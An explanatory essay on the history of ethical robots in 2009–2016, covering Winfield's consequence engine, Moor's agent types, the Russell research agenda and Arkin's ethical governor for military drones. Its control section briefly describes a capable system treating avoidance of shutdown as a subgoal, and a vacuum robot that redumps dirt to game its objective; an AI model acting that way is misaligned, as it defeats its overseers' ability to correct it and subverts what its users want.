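# Ethical Robots as a Response to AI Risk in the Early 2010s

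## What an ethical robot was meant to be

An ethical robot is a robot with a component that judges the robot's possible actions by ethical rules. Calling a robot ethical does not imply that it is a moral agent in the way a person is. A few research groups built or simulated such robots between about 2009 and 2016. In 2016, two of the builders, Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, presented the work as roboticists' response to calls for "robust and beneficial" artificial intelligence.

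*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014), from the Bristol laboratory, describes a thought experiment in which a robot and a person are heading for the same hole in the ground. The robot can stand still, turn left, go straight on, or turn right, where it will probably run into the person. Each outcome has a danger score from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), with 4 for a low-speed collision.

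| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls into the hole |

A robot that considered only its own safety would turn left or stand still, and the person would fall. Winfield and colleagues proposed that if the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot should take an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it should take the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here the person's danger scores differ, and the lowest is 4, for turning right, so the robot turns right and bumps into her before she reaches the edge.

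The rule puts the person's safety strictly above the robot's. Taken literally, it would send the robot into the hole to spare her a light knock, if such an option existed. Winfield described the same case for general readers in Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) and noted that the rule closely matches two of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics: a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm, and it must protect itself where that does not conflict with its other duties. He called the robot "minimally ethical" and did not expect an ethicist to accept it as ethical in any formal sense.

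### Two meanings of AI risk

People who warned about AI in these years had two different dangers in mind. One was that machines acting without close supervision, such as driverless cars, care robots and autonomous weapons, would cause accidents or make bad choices. The robot at the hole is an example of this danger, since even a simple robot can let somebody fall if its controller doesn't take her into account.

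The other danger was loss of control over superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described it as an existential risk, one that could end in human extinction, in the Oxford Martin School interview *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*.

In *Rise of Concerns About AI*, a viewpoint published in *Communications of the ACM* in October 2015, the computer scientists Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz distinguished loss of control from nearer problems. They wanted research on loss of control to continue even if researchers judged the risk to be very small and far off. But they urged their colleagues to concentrate on programming errors, cyberattacks, instructions that a machine follows too literally, muddled handovers between machine and operator, and the economic effects of automation. In their example of excessive literalness, a passenger asks a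 self-driving car to reach the airport as quickly as possible, and the car drives at 125 miles an hour. They also observed that many of the frightening stories about superintelligence are variations on this theme, so the near and distant dangers are at least partly related.

Most of the early work on ethical machines aimed to prevent accidents and bad choices. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, started from driverless trains and dismissed the idea that advanced robots would "enslave or exterminate us". Winfield (2014), in *Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein's monster*, likewise wrote that those who expected ever-cleverer machines to overwhelm humanity were wrong. Yet Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, argued for ethical robots by citing both the spread of care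 robots, driverless cars and military machines and public warnings from Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Citing them together makes it easy to mistake a robot that prevents collisions for an answer to a much larger worry.

### Machine ethics and Moor's four kinds of agent

Machine ethics is the attempt to make machines consider ethics when they choose actions. It differs from computer ethics, which deals with how people use computers, and it goes beyond ordinary product safety. Allen and colleagues argued that a machine that causes harm unknowingly may be no more to blame than a toaster that catches fire, but that this is little comfort to the people it hurts. A machine that works in places its designers did not foresee has to assess the harm its options might do and choose accordingly. Some of the resulting questions have no engineering answer. For instance, Allen and colleagues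 asked whether a good household robot should help a stranger when this delays its work for its owner.

The philosopher James Moor gave the field its usual vocabulary in 2006 by distinguishing four kinds of ethical agent. He restated them in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) and, for a wider public, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, as a cash machine does when it checks the balance and pays out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent can process ethical information about a variety of situations, work out what to do, and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor took his examples of this kind from fiction,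 chiefly Asimov's robots, because he thought no sophisticated explicit ethical agent existed yet. A full ethical agent, such as a normal adult human, makes these judgements too, but also has consciousness, free will and intentionality, meaning that its thoughts are about something.

Moor recommended that researchers aim for explicit agents. He thought full agents were too ambitious, at least for the time being, and implicit agents not ambitious enough.

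Winfield classed his own Bristol robot as an explicit agent in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015) because it predicts the results of its actions and applies a rule to choose between them. That classification is debatable, since the robot has one rule and considers one sort of harm, while Moor's explicit agents handle a variety of situations and conflicting principles. But Moor allowed that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree, and the robot is probably near the border.

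In Winfield's summary of the scheme, a full agent is a machine that can make moral judgements and justify them, so a robot able to justify its choices would belong to the most demanding of the four kinds. He thought his own robot fell short because it cannot choose how to behave, since the harm-minimising rules in its program compel each decision, and because it cannot justify a decision afterwards. He expected that a full agent would almost certainly need something close to human intelligence.

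Moor instead distinguished full agents by their consciousness, intentionality and free will, and thought explicit agents might also give justifications. He considered these justifications the best test of a robot's competence because people disagree about the right answers to ethical questions, so an examiner learns more from hearing the robot's reasons than from comparing its verdict with someone else's. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, accordingly read him as requiring explicit agents to justify what they do, and Vanderelst and Winfield wrote that explicitly ethical robots should be able to "both choose and justify" their actions.

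Part of the disagreement comes from the word "justify". A robot could report that it turned right because the person's danger score was 4 on that side and 10 everywhere else, and it would need only a record of the calculation to do so. Defending the rule itself to a person who objects to being knocked over for her own good is far harder, and Winfield's remark about human-level intelligence seems to apply to that task.

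### How a robot chooses, and where ethics can enter

A robot's sensors detect its surroundings, a program called the controller determines what to do, and motors carry it out. The part of the controller that selects the robot's next action is called action selection. In simple robots, this can be little more than a table that pairs stimuli with responses. According to Vanderelst and Winfield, most larger controllers fit a three-layer model. The top layer sets a goal, such as delivering a package to room 221. The middle layer turns the goal into tasks (follow the corridor, open the door), and the bottom layer turns each task into movements, such as raising an arm.

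Designers could in principle spread ethical judgement through all three layers, and Vanderelst and Winfield thought that human brains probably do something similar. They preferred a separate component because it can check behaviour just before the robot acts, as a last safeguard, and because engineers can examine it without understanding the whole machine. The systems that Dennis and Fisher surveyed used this component in three ways.

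The simplest ethical component is a veto. It checks each action the controller generates against a list of prohibitions and obligations, and blocks any action that breaks one. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor for military robots works this way. If a person were about to fall into a hole, a veto could stop the robot from driving into her, but it could not save her if that required a collision, because a controller designed only to reach its goal safely would never generate that action.

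A component can also rank all the options and pick the best, as the systems GenEth and Ethan do in quite different ways. It can then choose the rescue, provided that the rescue is among the options and the component has a description of what each option would bring about. That description is a substantial requirement. Ethan, for example, receives plans already labeled with the ethical principles they would affect.

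The Bristol group addressed this by having the robot produce the descriptions itself. Each of its robots carries an internal model, which simulates the robot and its surroundings. A module called the consequence engine uses this model to try out each possible action before the robot acts, and produces results like the danger scores in the table.

These arrangements overlap, because simulation only supplies predictions, and something must still rank them or rule some out. In *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (Robohub, 2014), Winfield described his engine as a kind of governor that runs alongside the controller and only rules out actions. In the hole example, though, ruling out three of the four actions amounts to ordering the fourth.

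Simulation suits physical dangers such as falls and collisions, but Dennis and Fisher pointed out that it cannot establish whether an action threatens a person's free will, and that it would probably predict poorly how private information might spread within a family. More recently, in *Mechanical Conscience* (2026), Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues described the governor and the consequence engine as the closest forerunners of their own design, but argued that both evaluate single actions or short plans. A long series of actions, each acceptable on its own, can still add up to conduct that nobody would accept.

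Wherever the component sits, it needs a standard for judging actions. One standard is consequences, by which the right action is the one that does the most good, or the least harm, to everyone it affects. Another is duty, by which an action is judged on whether it respects obligations, such as keeping promises or not injuring people, that can hold even when breaking them would have better results. Some philosophers, following W. D. Ross, speak of prima facie duties, each of which must be followed unless a weightier duty overrides it in a particular case.

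The rule for the hole is based only on consequences. A designer who worked with duties might choose the same action because the duty to rescue outweighs the duty not to injure, which the collision breaches. The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, whom Winfield consulted about his robot, thought that most moral philosophers would give consequences at least some weight, so she was willing to say that the robot attends to one kind of moral consideration. She thought it was a much stronger claim that the robot chooses the right action all things considered.

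*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is more sceptical of machine ethics, which it treats as ethics for machines as subjects, whereas most AI ethics concerns machines as objects that people use. It doubts that the notion is consistent. Weak versions count a machine as "having an ethics" on terms that nobody would normally think sufficient, while strong versions describe moral agents that do not currently exist. The first objection could be made to the robot at the hole, but it does not bear on whether such a robot would reduce the number of people who fall into holes.

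### Verification, validity, security and control

That practical question has several parts, and the most useful terms for them come from *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), the research agenda behind an open letter of the same year. It divides the ways an AI system can fail into four areas of research, and sums up three of them with a short question each.

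- Verification means showing that a system has certain formal properties: "Did I build the system right?"
- Validity means making sure that a system which meets its formal requirements does not behave in unwanted ways: "Did I build the right system?"
- Security means preventing deliberate manipulation by people with no authority over the system. Russell and colleagues gave it no question.
- Control means keeping meaningful human control over a system once it is running: "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"

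Readers can easily confuse verification with validity. A verified system comes with a theorem of the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". The theorem can be correct and the system can still do harm, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong thing to require. Russell and colleagues illustrated the second failure with a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner wants a clean floor. If the robot is required to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its container, it will dump the same dirt and clean it up again for ever.

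Both failures can happen in the hole example. Suppose ψ requires the robot to always take the action least dangerous to the person, and φ includes the assumption that she will keep walking in a straight line. If she was about to stop, φ is false and the robot knocks into her needlessly. If she is a worker who means to climb down into the hole, ψ is at fault, and the robot will obstruct her for as long as she tries. Moor similarly objected that Asimov's First Law might oblige a robot assistant to interfere with many of its owner's plans just because they involve some risk.

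The four terms apply to both meanings of AI risk, but they can involve very different problems in each, most clearly in the case of control. For a car, Russell and colleagues had in mind such things as the handover between automatic navigation and a human driver. Control is much harder for a very capable system. If the system selects whatever actions best complete its task, avoiding being switched off becomes a natural subgoal, because it cannot complete the task once it is off. The two-part rule for the hole does not cover an order to stop.

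## The written record: the calls, the robots and their dates

In the abstract of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) wrote that concerns about AI had prompted calls for robust and beneficial AI, and that roboticists had recently "responded by initiating the development of so-called ethical robots", which implies that the calls came before the robots. In the introduction, they wrote that roboticists had responded to "these worries", which include driverless cars that must choose whom to hit, and medical and military robots, as well as the recent high-profile warnings. This wording implies only that the builders shared the concerns behind the calls.

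They cited four works as the response: an article by Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson about a robot that reminds patients to take their medicine (2010), Ronald Arkin's case for ethical autonomy in military machines (2010), the Bristol robot at the hole (2014), and a robot by Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz that refuses some orders (2015). They cited a single comment as the call, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell published in *Nature* in May 2015. Three of the four works came before it, but it was only the latest of several documents that might count as calls, and the earliest of them date from about 2009.

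### The AAAI panel and *Moral Machines*

In 2008, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a learned society for AI researchers, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. The panel's 25 members met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. AAAI asked them to study public anxieties about AI and to consider, among other things, "policies that might constrain or bias the behaviors of autonomous and semiautonomous systems". That wording could cover rules built into a machine as well as rules for its makers.

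In August, co-chairs Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panel doubted there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, or any large-scale loss of control. The group that studied these fears suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. It still saw value in research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, to reduce surprises. A second group, which looked at nearer problems, wanted machines that could explain their reasoning and hand control smoothly to people.

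A third group discussed machines that might one day make high-stakes decisions, such as those about medical therapy and weapons targeting. The Andersons and Arkin were working in these two areas. However, the group focused on who would be liable for a machine's mistakes and how people would react to machines that seem to care about them. Panel members had reviewed attempts to formalise something like Asimov's laws, but the co-chairs' interim report contains no recommendation to build machines that apply ethical rules.

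Wallach and Allen (2009) remarked on their blog, in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, that no one from the machine ethics community, which was trying to build ethical robots, had attended the panel. Selman, in *Intelligence Explosion*, recalled that the panel thought the field needed careful study but no urgent action, and that warnings of risk came from outside AI and seemed alarmist. He added that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was starting to work.

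Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen had meanwhile published their own call, the book *Moral Machines* (2009). Winfield, Michael and colleagues quoted its central argument in *Machine Ethics*: people will be able to trust a machine that works away from its designers only if they are confident that its behaviour meets appropriate norms. To minimise harm, the machine must be "cognisant" of the harm its actions might do, at least in a metaphorical sense, and choose its actions accordingly. This argument is close to a specification for Winfield's consequence engine, and much more specific than anything the AAAI panel requested.

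*Moral Machines* is therefore a better candidate for the call that led researchers to build ethical robots, but two of the four teams had started work before it was published. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of ethical machines, lists designs by the Andersons and their collaborators from 2004, 2006 and 2008, and one by Arkin from 2007.

### The EPSRC Principles of Robotics

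In September 2010 two British research councils, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, held a retreat on robotics for people from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences. The participants drafted five rules and put them online in 2011. Boden, Bryson and colleagues published the rules in a journal as *Principles of robotics* (2017). Winfield was one of the fourteen authors.

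The rules are for people who design, sell and use robots. The second rule begins, "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents." According to the commentary, a robot is a tool, and if its actions break the law, one or more people always bear the legal and moral responsibility. Who is responsible depends on the case. Designers sometimes have to think ahead because a robot may learn and change its behaviour, users may make a robot do things its designers did not foresee, and a parent who buys a robot for a child may have to supervise the child.

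The fifth rule requires that it be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot. Boden and colleagues suggested a register like Britain's for cars, or an online licence naming the robot's maker and the person who acquired it. Under the other rules, designers should make robots safe and secure, like other products. They should not make robots solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security, or exploit vulnerable users by giving a machine the appearance of feelings.

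Boden and colleagues rejected Asimov's laws. They argued that no robot can know all the ways a person might come to harm, and that even people get confused about what an order means. Their most important objection was that the laws address robots as if they were people, when any law should address the humans who design and use robots. Winfield (2011) wrote on his blog that the group had replaced "laws for robots" with moral precepts for researchers, designers, manufacturers, suppliers and maintainers.

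Three years later he and his colleagues built a robot that follows something close to Asimov's First Law. The two positions are compatible, because a robot can apply a rule about harm while its makers remain answerable for what it does. In their 2016 paper, Vanderelst and Winfield repeated the view that robots are "simply tools of various kinds", and added that society needs ethical roboticists at least as much as ethical robots. But the Principles are weak evidence that anybody called for ethical robots. Under the Principles, designers should build machines that comply with the law. That requires only what Moor calls implicit ethical agents, because a machine can comply without reasoning about ethics.

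Boddington (2016) pointed out that if humans are responsible and robots are not, each robot that takes over a person's job replaces a responsible agent with a machine that bears no responsibility. The Principles do not resolve this. An ethical robot would fill part of the gap by considering some of the harms that the person used to watch for. But nobody could hold it to account afterwards, so someone would still need to identify a responsible human.

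### The open letter and its companion article

The words "robust and beneficial" come from the open letter of January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce existential risks, issued it after a conference in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January. The institute's website now dates the letter, by Russell and colleagues, to 28 October 2015, but sources from the time rule this out. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, carries the text and is dated 11 January. The news report *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) came out the next day, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call* reported more than 4,000 signatures by 18 January. The October date would wrongly place the letter after Russell's comment in *Nature*.

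The letter is short and general. Its signatories recommended research to ensure that increasingly capable systems are robust and beneficial, adding that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It doesn't mention machine ethics. When *AI Magazine* printed the letter by Russell and colleagues at the end of the year, the list of earliest signatories ended with two founders of machine ethics, James Moor and Wendell Wallach. None of the eight people who wrote the four works is on that list, but nearly 7,000 people had signed by then, and some of the eight may have been among them.

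Machine ethics does appear in the research agenda attached to the letter, the companion article described in the previous section. Russell and colleagues gave it one paragraph, under research in law and ethics, consisting of three questions:

- If a driverless car can avoid a heavy and almost certain material loss only by accepting a slight risk of hurting someone, what should it do?
- In what way should experts in law, ethics and policy involve the public in such decisions?
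- Should countries set standards for these choices?

A robot builder could help answer the first question, but it is about what the vehicle ought to do, which experiments with robots alone cannot settle. The other two are for governments and the public to answer. The paragraph contains no request for robots that foresee the consequences of their actions or justify their choices.

The agenda's pages on validity contain somewhat more support for machine ethics, and a reader looking for a call for ethical robots would find it there. Russell and colleagues wrote that engineers have to decide what good behaviour means in each area of use. They cited Wallach and Allen's point that some ethical theories may take too much computation to guide a machine in an emergency, so designers may need less demanding approximations. They thought that writing simplified rules for a self-driving car would probably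 require both ethicists and computer scientists, and that computer models of ethical reasoning might help show which methods were workable.

The article also cites the Bristol robot, but in its discussion of verification. Russell and colleagues named Winfield, Blum and Liu's 2014 paper among existing work on verifying "hybrid or robotic systems". They considered this work highly relevant but subject to the same difficulties as other approaches, such as a designer's incomplete knowledge of the robot's surroundings. The citation complicates the question of who responded to whom, because when Russell and colleagues issued their call, they already knew of one of the robots that supposedly answered it.

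Russell and colleagues expressed a reservation about the whole approach in the agenda's section on long-term research. They wrote that specifying human preferences explicitly "in the style of near-future machine ethics may not be practical" for agents that act "autonomously and powerfully across many domains". As an example, they said that nobody knew how to turn an entire body of law into a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes so that a machine can pick the best. Even a literal translation would work badly, because legislators write for people who will interpret the text case by case and who already share the values behind it.

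They considered it more promising for a machine to learn values while it runs. In inverse reinforcement learning, for example, a system observes a person's behavior and infers what that person prefers. Their reservation about having designers write preferences down does not apply to a robot with one rule about holes in the ground, because a designer can hope to do so in such a narrow setting. But the agenda treats the ethical robots' method as doubtful for the most powerful systems, even though readers in 2016 might take the agenda as an invitation to build such robots.

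### Russell's comment in *Nature*

The document that Vanderelst and Winfield cited as the call was on a different subject. Tegmark (2015), in *AI Ethics in Nature*, announced Russell's contribution, one of four perspectives on AI ethics published in *Nature*, as an article on lethal autonomous weapons. According to eeNews Europe, Russell worried that nobody had clearly defined "meaningful" in "meaningful human control", and that letting machines decide whom to kill could violate human dignity. He expected the technology, taken to its logical end, to produce millions of weapons that would leave people defenceless.

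Vanderelst and Winfield said the call was for robust and beneficial AI "through verification, validation and control, including machine ethics". That description fits the research agenda, which Russell also co-wrote, far better than an argument about weapons, so they probably cited the wrong publication. If they did mean the *Nature* comment, Arkin is an odd example of someone responding to it, because he wanted to make autonomous weapons obey the laws of war, while Russell feared what such weapons would do.

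### The calls and the robots in order

| Date | Possible call | Work cited as the response |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | AAAI panel's interim report; *Moral Machines* | |
| 2010 | | Anderson and Anderson; Arkin |
| 2011 | EPSRC Principles go online | |
| 2014 | | Winfield, Blum and Liu |
| January 2015 | Open letter and research agenda | |
| May 2015 | Russell's comment in *Nature* | |
| Autumn 2015 | | Briggs and Scheutz |

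If "calls" means the 2015 documents, the only ones that use the phrase "robust and beneficial", the statement in the 2016 abstract must be wrong about three of the four works. Briggs and Scheutz presented their robot at an AAAI symposium some months after the letter, so the letter could have influenced them. But by then Scheutz had been leading a US Navy project on robots and moral decisions for more than a year.

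Extending the list of calls back to 2009 helps only a little, by adding *Moral Machines*, which came out before the Bristol robot. Winfield certainly knew the book, but a citation doesn't show whether he read it before or after he had the idea. Documents are good evidence of when a work appeared and how its builders presented it, so they can rule out a cause that came too late. They don't show what a team would have done without a call.

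Winfield dismissed fears about AI in 2014, but he and Vanderelst introduced the same line of work in their 2016 and 2017 papers with high-profile warnings about AI. The robots' purpose had not changed. Public concern had grown, and the builders changed their presentation to connect their work to it, as researchers commonly do when a subject becomes prominent.

Influence in the other direction is easier to trace. Russell and colleagues cited Wallach and Allen, the EPSRC Principles and the Bristol robot, and two founders of machine ethics signed the letter early on. The looser claim in the introduction to the 2016 paper is also consistent with the dates. Driverless cars, care robots and armed drones were becoming more autonomous throughout these years, which could have prompted both the warnings and the robots without either causing the other.

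### What the teams wanted and who paid

The stated aims support this reading, since all four teams started from a machine with a definite job and none set out to control a superintelligence. The Andersons defined the goal of machine ethics as a machine "guided by an acceptable ethical principle or set of principles", and they tried this out in patient care. Arkin wanted military robots to obey the laws of war, and thought they might do so better than soldiers in some situations. Winfield looked for a minimal set of rules that would let a robot rescue somebody. Briggs and Scheutz wanted robots to refuse instructions when they had good reason to.

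Their funders had practical interests too. The US Army Research Office paid for Arkin's work on the ethical governor. In Britain, the EPSRC, which had hosted the drafting of rules for roboticists, also funded research on robots with rules of their own through a project called Verifiable Autonomy. A July 2015 post on the project's site, Verifiable Autonomy (2015), described the work on ethical robots by Winfield and the computer scientist Michael Fisher as part of the project. As its name suggests, its aim was to develop autonomous machines whose behaviour people could check.

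The largest sum on record for moral robots in these years came from the US Office of Naval Research, well before the open letter. Shepp (2014), in *Can You Teach A Robot Right From Wrong?*, put it at $7.5 million. Scheutz was the principal investigator, and GCN (2014) reported one of his test cases, in which a robot carrying urgently needed medicine to a field hospital comes across a wounded soldier and must decide whether to drop its cargo and carry the soldier instead.

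Paul Bello, who directed the naval office's cognitive science programme, explained the funding by pointing to Google's self-driving cars. They were already legal in several states, and researchers were "playing catch-up" on the ethical and legal questions. He did not want the armed forces to be equally unprepared where lives were at stake. Worry about AI, in the ordinary sense of the word, was already prompting research funding in 2014, but this worry was about the pace of automation.

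On 15 January 2015 Elon Musk announced a $10 million donation, connected with the letter, for research grants that the Future of Life Institute would administer. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the institute planned to give most of the grants to AI researchers and the rest to AI-related work in fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy. Machine ethics could qualify, but the grants came too late to fund the two works of 2010 or the robot that Winfield and his colleagues described in 2014.

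The Campaign also announced a public debate on autonomous weapons that month between Arkin and Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch. Thomas Dietterich, who had sat on the AAAI panel and signed the letter, was to moderate. Arkin had already been defending his position for years.

### How large the response was

The effort to build ethical robots was small. Vanderelst and Winfield wrote in their 2017 paper that they knew of only two projects that had equipped robots with even limited moral principles, the Andersons' and their own. They classed Arkin's work as simulation and did not count Briggs and Scheutz's robot, although a year earlier they had cited both as part of the roboticists' response.

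By 2019 the total had risen to five. Winfield and colleagues kept the Bristol robots, listed the Andersons' later system GenEth, and now included Briggs and Scheutz's robot, though they noted that it may be only implicitly ethical because it refuses orders that would harm it. They also added a robot by Selmer Bringsjord's group that guards a prisoner of war and must decide whether to retaliate when attacked, and one by Arkin's group that steps in when a conversation between a patient and a health adviser goes wrong. They described all five as proofs of concept with very limited ethics, in constrained laboratory settings.

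The count is much higher if it includes software. Tolmeijer and colleagues searched eight databases, checked for other work by the authors they found, and ended up with 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines. They left out purely theoretical papers and papers not mainly about ethical behaviour. Only about a quarter of the papers involved a robot, real or simulated. The survey includes machines by the Andersons, Arkin and Winfield, but not the one by Briggs and Scheutz.

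The publication years in the survey are the best evidence that the calls had some effect. One of the 49 papers dates from 1994. Another 24 appeared between 2003 and 2014, about two a year, and the remaining 24 between 2015 and 2018, about six a year. The rate roughly tripled after the open letter. Some of the increase is probably an artefact of how the papers were selected. When an author had described similar systems in several papers, Tolmeijer and colleagues kept only the most comprehensive, which will often be a later one. AI research as a whole was also growing quickly, and the four papers from 2015 must have been under way before the letter could have had much influence.

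Even as the numbers grew, there was little testing. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that over half of the papers had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios with results that looked reasonable. The rest were split about equally between formal proofs and tests that compared a machine's output with the judgement of experts, lay people or the law. Authors rarely published their code, and about three-quarters of the machines needed a person to prepare the input. There were no benchmarks, few data sets, and no consensus on what the correct output would be.

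The three teams that the survey covers used quite different kinds of evidence. Tolmeijer and colleagues classed Arkin's governor as informally evaluated, on example scenarios. They recorded that the Andersons tested their 2014 system against experts' verdicts, and that the Bristol group tested its robots against laws, presumably Asimov's.

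## Simulated missions: a governor for military robots

In 2009 Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology used simulated drone missions to test their ethical governor, which can veto a military robot's attacks. It sits at the end of the control program, just before the weapons, in much the same place as the consequence engine that Winfield's group built later. Arkin took the name from James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines running within safe limits.

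### Arkin's case for ethical autonomy

Arkin hoped that using robots in war would mean fewer civilian deaths, though he did not expect them to behave perfectly. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he gave several reasons why they might do better than soldiers. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target's identity. It could carry sensors that soldiers lack, such as radar that penetrates walls, and combine reports from many sources faster than a person can. It would feel no fear or anger. It could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe, which may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report their violations, and its presence might deter some violations.

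Arkin took his evidence about soldiers from a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging property needlessly, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Fewer than half said they would report a member of their team for unethical behaviour. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat people as those with low levels.

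These figures show that soldiers often fall short, but not that a robot would do better, since there was no such robot to compare with them. Much of the mistreatment in the survey also didn't involve the use of weapons, which is all the governor controls. Arkin wrote that it was too early to tell whether the work would succeed, and listed recognizing combatants and civilians among the "daunting problems" that remained.

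### How the governor checks an attack

The governor uses a stored list of rules. Each rule has a plain-language description, a note of its source, a marker showing whether it is active on this mission, and a logical formula. Some rules are prohibitions, which come from the laws of war or the rules of engagement. The rules of engagement are orders that specify when and where a force may fight on a given mission. Other rules are obligations to use force, which come only from the rules of engagement.

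Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, set out the check that follows when the controller proposes an attack:

1. The governor turns sensor data, maps and mission orders into logical statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" (the area where the orders permit attacks) or "the target is near a medical facility".
2. It checks that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. If not, the robot holds its fire and may try to get a better look.
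3. It tests all the active prohibitions. If even one applies, it blocks the attack.
4. If no prohibition applies, it looks for an obligation. At least one rule of engagement must require force in this situation, or the robot holds its fire and continues its mission.
5. If force is required, it compares the expected harm to civilians with the military importance of the target, and blocks the attack if the harm would be excessive.

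The whole test fits in one formula. Let D mean that the robot has identified the target, F₁ to Fₙ that each prohibition applies, O₁ to Oₘ that each obligation applies, and P that the expected harm is proportionate. The governor permits an attack only if

D ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ … ∨ Fₙ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₘ) ∧ P

is true, where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". When a prohibition blocks an attack, the governor reports which rule was responsible, so that the planning software or a human commander can choose another course. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot instead asks friendly forces to take a prisoner.

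The formula makes it much more dangerous for programmers to leave a prohibition out of the rulebook than an obligation. Without the prohibition, the robot may attack somebody whom the law protects, whereas a missing obligation causes it to hold its fire when its commanders wanted it to attack.

### The cemetery and the convoy

Arkin's group ran the governor in MissionLab, a program for planning and simulating robot missions. A simulated drone followed a set path over an area with two kill zones. The group set the drone's controller to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to stop.

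In one scenario the drone finds enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery, inside a kill zone. The relevant prohibition protects cultural property, and its formula is

TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

where "discriminated" means identified. The drone has identified the fighters, so the first part is true. The governor treats a cemetery as a cultural landmark, so the second part is true as well. The prohibition therefore applies, and the governor blocks the attack without needing to consider whether the rules of engagement require one. The drone goes back to its mission and reports the reason.

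The scenario came from a real event, reported by the Associated Press in September 2006, in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The governor made the same decision people had made, which is reassuring but isn't evidence that it would outperform them.

In the other scenario, an enemy convoy is near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. No prohibition rules out every attack, and a rule of engagement requires the drone to attack convoys. The governor permits an attack that it estimates will spare both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. It does so because "ethical" here means lawful, and the law it encodes tolerates unintended civilian deaths if they are not excessive.

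Both runs show that the program applies its rules as written. They provide little evidence of how it would perform on a real battlefield, because the simulation supplied the facts on which the rules depend. The program did not have to distinguish fighters from other mourners in camera images, and the cemetery was already on the map. If the cemetery had been missing from the map, the second part of the formula would have been false and the prohibition would not have applied.

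Arkin's group also built a component, the "ethical adaptor," for cases in which the robot's predictions are wrong. It compares the damage the robot predicted with the damage that the robot or nearby troops later observe. If the damage is significantly worse than predicted, the adaptor raises a number called "guilt" and progressively disables the robot's weapons. Above a maximum value, the robot can no longer attack anything until people have reviewed the mission, though it can still be used for reconnaissance. In the test scenario, a drone predicts no civilian casualties from its first attack, and ground forces then find that it has killed two noncombatants. The adaptor can make a repeat less likely only after somebody has died. Its thresholds and weights were arbitrary values chosen for the demonstration.

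### Responsibility and overrides

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that it is unethical to use fully autonomous weapons, because somebody must be responsible for any war crime and it would be unjust to blame the officer who sent the machine. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan replied that a system could make people accept responsibility explicitly before a mission. Their program, the responsibility advisor, first checks the operator's authorisation and training date. The operator then selects a mission, reads an explanation and related cases for each obligation to use force, and accepts the obligations one at a time. Next, the advisor presents any prohibitions that have changed since the operator was trained. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility.

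The advisor creates a clear record, but a signature alone doesn't answer Sparrow's complaint about fairness. It is fair to blame an operator only for behaviour he or she could foresee. Arkin and colleagues recognised this, and kept neural networks and similar learning methods out of the ethical components so that people could inspect every rule. That makes the rules predictable, but not the sensors and software that identify objects for the governor.

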